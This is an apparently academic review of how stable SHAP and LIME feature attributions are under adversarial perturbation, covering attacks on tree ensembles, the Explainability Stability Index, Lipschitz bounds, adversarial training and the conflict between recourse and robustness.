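Square Attack cuts XGBoost's index on the phishing data to 0.362, although the model looks almost invulnerable when tested with ZOO alone. The gap between the two attacks on XGBoost was consistent across five random seeds, averaging between 0.53 and 0.58 on every dataset, with standard deviations of at most 0.035.

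ZOO fails because its small nudges to each feature rarely cross a split point, so the estimated slope is usually zero. More queries didn't help. On the phishing data, XGBoost's index stayed at 0.920 when ZOO ran for 200 rounds instead of 20. Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that the failure is intrinsic to the model's flat surface. But neither of their two tests varied the size of the nudge, and a larger nudge would cross more splits.

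They also suggest that ZOO works better against forests when there are fewer features, citing an index of 0.949 on UNSW-NB15 and 0.679 on NF-ToN-IoT. But their results table gives 0.806 for UNSW-NB15. HIKARI-2021 also doesn't fit the pattern, because it has the most features but the forest's lowest index under ZOO, 0.654.

They recommend Square Attack as the main benchmark for tree ensembles. It is clearly better than ZOO, but an attack that uses the structure of the trees should be better still. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, showed how to find the smallest label-flipping change exactly, by writing the trees as a set of linear constraints with whole-number variables. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, used that exact minimum to grade faster attacks on a boosted-tree model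 of handwritten digits:

| Attack | Perturbation size ÷ exact minimum | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search | 1 | 375 |
| Their search, which changes one tree's leaf at a time | 2.07 | 0.24 |
| Cube (random search) | 4 | 4.42 |
| HopSkipJump | 8.36 | 1.8 |

The table doesn't include Square Attack, but Cube is also a random search, and its result suggests that the index of 0.362 may still make XGBoost look better than it is.

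An exact search can also prove that no label flip exists within ε, which a failed random search can't. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, made two tree-specific methods 7.7 times faster on average by first searching only the features that earlier attacks had changed most often. If this reduced search finds no label flip, the full search must still run to prove that none exists. On the two datasets they use as examples, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the attacks.

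None of these searches is designed to find a changed explanation. A proof that the label can't flip doesn't show how far the ranking can move, and an attack that changes a few features will probably shift the ranking less than one that changes them all.

### The Explainability Stability Index

Attributions drifted under both ZOO and Square Attack, including for XGBoost, whose accuracy ZOO barely affected. In a tree model, a perturbation can change the SHAP values without changing the label, because it can cross splits whose effects on the total score cancel out or are too small to change the label. The explanations came from TreeSHAP, so none of the drift is sampling noise.

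To summarise the drift, Rajhans and Khawarey introduce the Explainability Stability Index (ESI). With D(ε) as the average drift at limit ε,

ESI = 1 − the average of D(ε) / D(ε_max) over ε from 0 to ε_max

They describe ESI as running from 0, when drift reaches its final level immediately, to 1, when the inputs don't change. But ESI divides by the final drift, so it doesn't reflect how large the drift is. Any drift curve that rises from zero in a straight line averages half its final value, so it scores 0.5. The loan model's drift under the sign step is 0.725 × ε, so its ESI is 0.5. Multiplying every weight by ten would multiply the drift by ten and leave the ESI at 0.5. LIME without bins has no drift on this model, so it is as stable as an explanation can be, but its ESI is undefined because calculating it requires dividing zero by zero.

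If drift never falls as ε increases, the lowest possible ESI depends on how many values of ε are tested. Ten values make nine intervals, so if drift is complete at the first step and then stays level, the trapezoid rule gives an average of (0.5 + 8) / 9 = 0.944 and an ESI of 0.056. XGBoost's reported ESI on HIKARI-2021 under ZOO equals this minimum. With 100 values, drift that was complete at the first step would give an ESI of 0.005. XGBoost's score therefore means that nearly all the drift had happened by ε = 0.033, but it doesn't show how large the drift was.

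The paper nevertheless cites XGBoost's ESI of 0.06 to 0.16 under ZOO as evidence of substantial drift. The index can't support that claim, though the paper's drift curves could.

### Do forests explain more stably than boosted trees?

Rajhans and Khawarey argue that the forest's explanations are more stable than XGBoost's, possibly because a forest averages its trees while boosting adds up many small corrections. The first two columns of results come from single runs, and the last two from repeating the ZOO comparison with five seeds.

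| Dataset | ESI under ZOO, forest and XGBoost | ESI under Square Attack, forest and XGBoost | Forest minus XGBoost, ZOO | Seeds with the forest ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.287, 0.111 | 0.230, 0.117 | 0.125 ± 0.087 | 4 of 5 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.142, 0.068 | 0.184, 0.155 | 0.067 ± 0.015 | 5 of 5 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.214, 0.159 | both about 0.105 | 0.025 ± 0.082 | 3 of 5 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.140, 0.056 | 0.093, 0.176 | 0.064 ± 0.068 | 4 of 5 |

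Under ZOO, the forest probably has the higher ESI on at least two datasets. If the five seeds are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the average difference excludes zero on UNSW-NB15 and, narrowly, on the phishing data, but includes zero on the other two. The Square Attack comparison matters more, because ZOO may perturb the two models to different degrees. Under that attack, the forest has the higher ESI on two datasets, ties on the third and has the lower ESI on HIKARI-2021.

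The paper reports that under Square Attack on HIKARI-2021, XGBoost's drift started at 63% of its final level and climbed gradually, while the forest's started at 86%. ESI is higher for gradual curves, so XGBoost scored as more stable (0.176 against 0.093), even though its absolute drift was about ten times as large (0.063 to 0.101 per feature, against 0.008 to 0.010).

Rajhans and Khawarey correctly call this an artefact of the normalisation, but the same normalisation produced all the results that favour the forest. If it can reverse the order on HIKARI-2021, the ESI differences on the other datasets aren't evidence about the size of the drift either. They warn that ESI is best read as a profile of one model, but later recommend it for choosing between models.

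XGBoost's SHAP values are in log-odds and the forest's are in probabilities, so the tenfold difference in absolute drift doesn't show which model's values drifted more. In the same unit, XGBoost's drift could be larger or smaller than the forest's, depending on how confident XGBoost was. The forest's drift isn't negligible. An average of 0.010 per feature adds up to 0.83 over 83 features, while the prediction itself can't move by more than 1. The difference in units also affects the paper's heatmaps, in which XGBoost's drift on the phishing data looks much stronger.

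The claim is therefore unproven. A fair test would explain both models' outputs as probabilities, use the same perturbed inputs for both, plus inputs chosen to attack each model, and compare the rankings. It would also vary the number and depth of the trees, since the two models differed in depth as well as in how they combine trees.

When Rajhans and Khawarey added Square Attack examples to the phishing training data, XGBoost's robustness index under that attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while the forest's fell by 0.049. They report these changes only for accuracy, so their results don't show whether retraining made the explanations more stable.

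### Showing the whole curve

A single index hides the information that a reader most needs, such as whether the ranking changed before the label did. It is better to report the absolute drift, a rank measure and the flip rate (the share of inputs whose predicted class changed) at every ε. For the loan applicant under the sign step, the figures are:

| ε | Drift, in log-odds | Spearman's ρ | Decision |
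|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.036 | 1 | approved |
| 0.10 | 0.073 | 0.8 | approved |
| 0.15 | 0.109 | 0.8 | refused |
| 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.6 | refused |

The ESI for this curve is 0.5, the same as if the ranking had never changed. In the table, the ranking changes before the decision does, and it does not change again at ε = 0.15, when the decision becomes a refusal.

For a whole test set, the flip rate replaces the decision column, and the other two columns need both a median and a worst case. To compare models whose attributions differ in scale, a researcher can also report the total change as a share of the total clean attribution, which is 27% for this applicant at ε = 0.20. However, this share becomes very large when an input's clean attributions are all close to zero.

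Tests of tree ensembles need more closely spaced values of ε near zero. On HIKARI-2021, most of the drift had already happened by the first non-zero value of ε, so the published curves can't show how small a change would have been enough to cause it.

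## What makes the rankings steadier and what can be guaranteed

Random sampling, abrupt jumps in an explanation and a steep model can each make a ranking unsteady. Taking more samples reduces the random differences between runs. Averaging an explanation over nearby inputs evens out the jumps. Training a smoother model limits how far the score, and therefore the explanation, can move.

*ABLE* (2025), which builds local models from adversarial pairs, criticises LIME for instability and poor fidelity, and points to its reliance on random perturbations. More samples make LIME's results more consistent between runs, but they don't prevent ranking changes caused by a real change in the model's output, and can even make clean and perturbed explanations match less often. Suppose the bank draws new background rows for every explanation of the loan applicant. With a large enough background, the sign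 step at ε = 0.1 swaps income and debt. The clean and perturbed explanations put these two features in different orders 63% of the time with 100 rows and 97% of the time with 1,000, because there is less noise to hide the swap.

### Averaging over nearby inputs

A researcher can average SHAP values over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does with gradients. The table shows the averages for example B, whose SHAP values jump at a = 0, where the model switches from b to c. Each copy adds normally distributed noise to a and leaves the other features unchanged.

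| Standard deviation of the noise | SHAP of a, b, c at a = 0.1 | SHAP of a, b, c at a = −0.1 | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.20 | −0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.34, 0.42, 0.12 | 0.06, 0.08, 0.18 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.22, 0.27, 0.15 | 0.18, 0.23, 0.15 | 1 |

With enough noise, the ranking no longer changes. But the averaged explanation still ranks b first at a = −0.1, where the model's output does not depend on b, so the averaging has removed a real local difference along with the jump.

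Averaging an attribution over noise guarantees a limit on how much it can change, even where the model's output jumps. If the attribution always lies within a range of width R and the noise has standard deviation σ, the average changes by at most about 0.4 × R / σ per unit of distance the input moves. The attribution of b lies between 0 and 0.5, so with σ = 1, moving the input by 0.2 can change the average by at most 0.04, which is the change shown in the table. The guarantee applies to the exact average. Estimating it from 100 noisy copies requires computing 100 explanations and leaves some sampling error.

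LINEX, a more selective alternative to LIME proposed by Dhurandhar and colleagues, fits a linear model in two or more neighbourhoods of the input. Each neighbourhood has its own coefficients, and the explanation is their sum across neighbourhoods. The procedure adjusts one neighbourhood's coefficients at a time so that the sum fits best there, while the others stay fixed. No coefficient may exceed γ in absolute value.

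In their example with features x and y, the best slope for x was −0.033 in the narrow neighbourhood and 0.084 in the wide one. Each turn pushes the narrow coefficient down or the wide one up, until they reach −γ and +γ and cancel out. For y, the best slopes were 0.098 and 0.102. The wide coefficient rises to γ, the narrow one settles at 0.098 − γ, and the sum is 0.098. (This calculation assumes that the features are uncorrelated and ignores LINEX's separate limit on the total size of the coefficients.)

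LINEX drops a feature whose effect changes sign nearby, and otherwise keeps the smaller slope. This is sensible for someone who wants only dependable features, though it hides that such a feature can matter a lot on either side of the sign change. The theory describes which features LINEX keeps for a given set of neighbourhoods, but it doesn't limit how far the explanation can move when an attacker changes the input.

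### How far a SHAP value can move

A smooth model does limit this. Suppose the score changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, where distance is the square root of the summed squared changes. The limit for SHAP with fixed background data follows in three steps:

1. SHAP's mixed inputs move no farther than x does, so if x moves by a distance s, v(S) changes by at most L × s.
2. A feature's contribution to a set is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Both terms can change by L × s in opposite directions, so the contribution changes by at most 2L × s.
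3. A SHAP value is a weighted average of these contributions, with weights that add up to 1. It therefore also changes by at most 2L × s.

If the higher-ranked of two features loses 2L × s in absolute attribution and the lower-ranked one gains as much, the gap between them shrinks by 4L × s, so their order stays the same if the original gap was larger than that. With L = 1 and a perturbation of size s = 0.05, any original gap above 0.2 is enough.

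For the loan model, L is the length of the weight vector, √(1.0² + 0.8² + 0.5² + 0.6²) = 1.5, so the gap must exceed 6 times the distance. The shortest step that actually swaps two features is also easy to calculate because the model is linear.

| Neighbours in the ranking | Gap | Order guaranteed up to a distance of | Shortest step that swaps them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and debt | 0.10 | 0.017 | 0.078 |
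| Debt and tenure | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.530 |
| Tenure and utilisation | 0.18 | 0.030 | 0.230 |

The guarantee is conservative by a factor of five to eight. It still ensures that income and debt remain the top two features up to a distance of 0.083, but it guarantees their order only up to 0.017. A sign step that changes all four features by ε covers a distance of 2ε, so these limits correspond to an ε of about 0.042 and 0.008. In data with many features, the guarantee will rarely cover the order of features with attributions near zero.

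The guaranteed distances depend on the gap divided by L, so a smaller L doesn't help if the gaps shrink by the same factor. For example, halving every weight in the loan model halves both L and every gap, which leaves the guaranteed distances unchanged.

The bound also gives no guarantee for a tree ensemble, because the ensemble's score jumps at split points and so no finite L exists. This is true even though TreeSHAP has no sampling noise.

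Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove the corresponding result for the whole vector of SHAP values. With n features, the length of the change in that vector is at most 2√n × L times the distance the input moves. For the loan applicant's sign step at ε = 0.2, the bound is 2.4 and the actual change is 0.30.

Their result also covers conditional SHAP, which avoids imaginary applicants by filling in missing features with values that fit the known ones, but the guarantee is much weaker. L becomes L + 2BM, where B is the largest absolute output and M limits how fast the distribution of the missing features can change with the known ones. If SHAP explains the loan model's probabilities, L is at most 0.375 and B is 1. If the features are also normally distributed and only debt and utilisation are correlated, Lin and colleagues' formula for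 M raises the constant from 0.375 to 1.53 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 4.79 at a correlation of 0.95.

Lin and colleagues tested the limits with a logistic regression on four synthetic features, using 2,500 pairs of clean and randomly perturbed inputs. The changes stayed within the limits, often by a wide margin. When two features had a correlation of 1, the limit for conditional SHAP was infinite, but the largest observed change was finite.

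Lin and colleagues also show that changing the attribution rule helps little. Any rule that keeps each attribution between the feature's smallest and largest contribution has the same factor of 2√n. An explanation that never changes avoids this factor, but only because it ignores the contributions. They conclude that the robustness of an attribution in some sense reduces to the robustness of the model, which is a good reason to make the model more robust first.

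### What carries over to LIME and to real data

Lin and colleagues treat LIME as a weighted regression on whether each feature is present, which is how LIME works on text and images. Its coefficients are then weighted sums of the model's outputs, so they too can move only a limited amount if the model is smooth. For some kernels, including a completely flat one, each coefficient has the same 2L limit as a SHAP value. Lin and colleagues give no simple formula for LIME's usual kernel.

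LIME's default version for tabular data has no such limit. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) note that binning can give two arbitrarily close inputs completely different explanations, however smooth the model is. This happened to the applicant whose income crossed a quartile. Robust training can't remove this cause of instability, but turning off binning does.

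A single steep spot makes L large for the whole model. Khan and colleagues therefore require the limit to hold only for most pairs of nearby inputs from the data. They define an explainer's astuteness as the probability that the explanations of two such inputs differ by at most λ times the distance between the inputs. If the limit L holds for at least a share 1 − α of the pairs, SHAP's astuteness for λ = 2√n × L is at least 1 − β, where β may be larger than α.

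How much larger β is depends on the mixed inputs. A model can be smooth between real applicants but steep between the artificial ones that SHAP creates, and the proof handles this only by assuming something about how the data are distributed. The guarantee is also weak protection against an attack. Even with β = 0.01, one nearby pair in a hundred may break the limit, and an attacker looks for those pairs and can use perturbed inputs that don't resemble the data.

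Khan and colleagues compared SHAP with LIME on four benchmark datasets, but their results are poor evidence that either explainer is steadier. LIME had the higher astuteness on all four datasets with a neural network, while SHAP had the higher astuteness on three of the four with logistic regression. They also used the same values of λ for both explainers, although LIME's coefficients and SHAP's contributions can be on different scales.

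### Training a smoother model

The simplest way to make a neural network smoother is weight decay, which penalizes squared weights during training. Smaller weights reduce the layers' norms, and the product of those norms is an upper limit on L. This limit can be far above the true L, which is hard to compute for a realistic network, so applying weight decay is easier than evaluating the guarantee.

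Lin and colleagues trained networks with different amounts of weight decay to predict the quality of 4,898 white wines from 11 features. They computed exact Shapley values from all 2,048 feature sets for 500 wines, before and after random perturbations. The values changed less in networks with more weight decay, whichever way SHAP filled in the missing features. The same happened on three image datasets.

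Lin and colleagues report a similar improvement in Spearman correlation on the wine data and on MNIST, for LIME as well as SHAP. This is more useful than a smaller change in the attributions, which could just mean that they had all shrunk, as in the loan model with halved weights. The perturbations were random, so the experiments don't show how stable the rankings are under a targeted attack. Accuracy hardly changed on the wine data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, but strong weight decay reduced it for a larger network on photographs.

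Khan and colleagues instead capped the norm of each layer during training. With a tighter cap, SHAP reached an astuteness of 1 at a smaller λ. The theory predicts this, but shrinking every attribution would produce the same pattern, and the test doesn't measure rankings.

Adversarial training smooths a model less directly. At each step, the trainer perturbs examples to attack the current model, then updates the model to classify them correctly. Because the sign step shifts a linear model's score more when the sum of its absolute slopes is larger, training tends to keep this sum small relative to the margin, the distance of the score from the threshold. With a ten-step attack, each round of training takes roughly eleven times as much computation.

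#### Why robust models' gradients point at the boundary

In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) explain what such training does to gradients. The normal of a decision boundary is the direction perpendicular to it. In a linear model, the normal and the gradient both lie along the direction of the weights, so they match everywhere.

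A ReLU network is linear only within small regions. If the decision boundary nearest to x lies in another region, the gradient at x may be perpendicular to a boundary that would exist only if the linear function around x continued beyond its region.

Suppose the gradient is robust, meaning that it changes by at most λ per unit of distance around x, and the nearest point on the decision boundary is a distance t away. The gradient at that point is normal to the boundary, so the gradient at x differs from this normal by at most λ × t. With λ = 0.5 and t = 0.2, the difference is at most 0.1.

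The same argument applies to any other boundary point within the area where λ holds. If two pieces of boundary are 0.20 and 0.21 away, their normals can differ by at most 0.5 × (0.20 + 0.21) = 0.205. This rules out the case Madaan and colleagues found troublesome for LIME, in which several pieces at similar distances have very different slopes.

On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues measured an average distance of 8.48 between the gradient at the input and the gradient at the nearest boundary they could find. For three adversarially trained networks, the average was between 0.41 and 2.25. Two vectors of length 1 can't be more than 2 apart, so these gradients weren't all of unit length, and smaller gradients in the adversarially trained networks could account for some of the drop.

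The result concerns gradients rather than SHAP or LIME. It probably carries over to unbinned LIME with a narrow kernel, which approximates the gradient. It is less informative about SHAP, which also depends on mixed inputs far from x.

#### A test on clinical models

In a 2026 clinical study, Karikari tested adversarial training on a random forest for diabetes and on logistic regressions for heart disease and stroke. The attacks changed patients' values only within clinically plausible limits. They relied on the values that could change most rather than those with the most influence on the model overall. In the diabetes example, the attack changed the top SHAP feature that a clinician would see.

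Adversarial training stopped every tested attack on all three models. The other defence, winsorisation, clips extreme values before they reach the model. It helped the logistic regressions only against attacks that pushed values to their limits. It failed completely on the random forest, because the attack on that model made small changes to many values and left nothing extreme to clip.

A stronger attack might still succeed against the forest. The attack used here was HopSkipJump, which needed changes about eight times the smallest possible when Zhang and colleagues tested it on boosted trees. Adversarial training isn't a dependable remedy for forests, since it slightly lowered one forest's robustness in Rajhans and Khawarey's phishing experiment.

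Features can swap places in the ranking while the label stays the same, so a defence that stops label flips may not keep the ranking steady. Karikari found that manipulating the explanations was also very difficult after the defences were applied, and linked this to the limits on plausible changes, but the study's abstract gives no figure for how stable the rankings were.

### Guarantees about something other than a steady ranking

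Wang and Jia's EnsembleSHAP explains classifiers that take a majority vote over random subsets of the features. To score a feature, it takes the share of the subsets containing it that vote for the predicted class, and divides that share by the total number of features.

Suppose the bank decided by a vote over all six pairs of features, with the other two features set to their averages each time. For the clean applicant, the three pairs that include income and the pair of tenure and utilisation vote to approve, and the other two vote to refuse. A feature's score is the share of its three pairs that vote to approve, divided by four, the number of features. Income scores 0.25, tenure and utilisation score 0.17 each, and debt scores 0.08. The scores add up to 0.67, the share of votes for approval.

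The sign step at ε = 0.1 leaves all six votes unchanged, so the scores don't change either, even though the same step swaps the top two SHAP features of the original model. This steadiness comes from counting votes instead of using the continuous score. The bank would also have to adopt the voting model, since the scores explain only that model.

Wang and Jia prove that when an attack flips the prediction, some of the altered features must rank near the top. This guarantee is meant to expose attacks rather than keep rankings stable, and meeting it often requires the ranking to change.

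Once the voting model is in use, the method adds only about 0.03 seconds per explanation because it reuses the votes. Ordinary SHAP or LIME would have to run the whole vote for each of its samples, which takes a million model runs with 1,000 samples and 1,000 subsets per vote.

The word "stability" can mislead in a similar way. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) use it to describe the prediction rather than the feature ranking. They keep an explanation's selected features, mask the rest, and then reveal a limited number of the masked features at random. The stability rate is the probability that the prediction stays the same. About 150 random draws are enough to estimate this probability to within 0.1 with 90% confidence.

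In the loan example, suppose the explanation selects only income and the other features start at their averages. The score is 1.0, so the model approves. Revealing the applicant's real debt, tenure and utilisation, in any combination, never lowers the score below 0.08, so the explanation has a stability rate of 100%. Yet the sign step at ε = 0.1 moves income out of first place. The guarantee covers only the prediction for a fixed x, so it doesn't show how the ranking responds to a changed input.

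### A steady explanation can't always show how to change a decision

Some users want an explanation to tell them what to change, which researchers call recourse. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that this goal can conflict with stability.

They call an attribution method recourse sensitive if its attributions, read as a direction, always point towards a change that would help the user enough, whenever such a change exists within the distance the user can move. The length of the attribution vector doesn't matter. The theorem makes four assumptions:

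- The benefit to the user depends only on the model's output before and after the change.
- For some output, staying put isn't good enough but moving to some other output is.
- The possible inputs include a straight line longer than the distance the user can move, and the user may move along it.
- The user can change every feature, only a limited number of them, or only move in certain directions.

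Under these assumptions, for at least one continuous model, no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and continuous. For example, take f(x) = x², where the user wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by at most 1.5. Moving left works for any x up to 0.42, and moving right works for any x from −0.42 upwards. The attribution must therefore be negative below −0.42 and positive above 0.42. A continuous attribution has to pass through zero somewhere in between, where it gives the user no direction even though both directions work.

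SHAP with a background of zero gives x an attribution of x². This is continuous, but it is positive at x = −1, where increasing x would never raise the output by 1. Unbinned LIME gives the slope, 2x, which gives the correct direction everywhere except at x = 0, where it is zero. Both methods are stable here but fail on recourse.

Some models avoid the conflict described in the theorem. If the user wants a particular class and the inputs in that class form a convex set, as they do in the loan model, the direction to the nearest such input is both continuous and recourse sensitive. After the sign step at ε = 0.2, the applicant's shortest way back to the threshold is to raise income by 0.089 and tenure by 0.044, and to lower debt by 0.071 and utilisation by 0.053. The proportions are the same for every refused applicant, so the ranking never changes.

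Suppose instead that the model approves everyone outside a circle and refuses everyone inside it. The shortest way out is to the left for someone just left of the centre and to the right for someone just right of it. An attacker could reverse the advice by changing the input slightly, even though the advice would be correct both times. The directions tie only at the centre, but Fokkema and colleagues point out that everyone near such a point is affected, because a small change can take them across it.

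They would put recourse first when the two goals conflict. Reporting every direction that works, instead of choosing one, can reduce the conflict. In the x² example, users between −0.42 and 0.42 would then see both options, so a small step could add or remove an option but couldn't replace "move left" with "move right".
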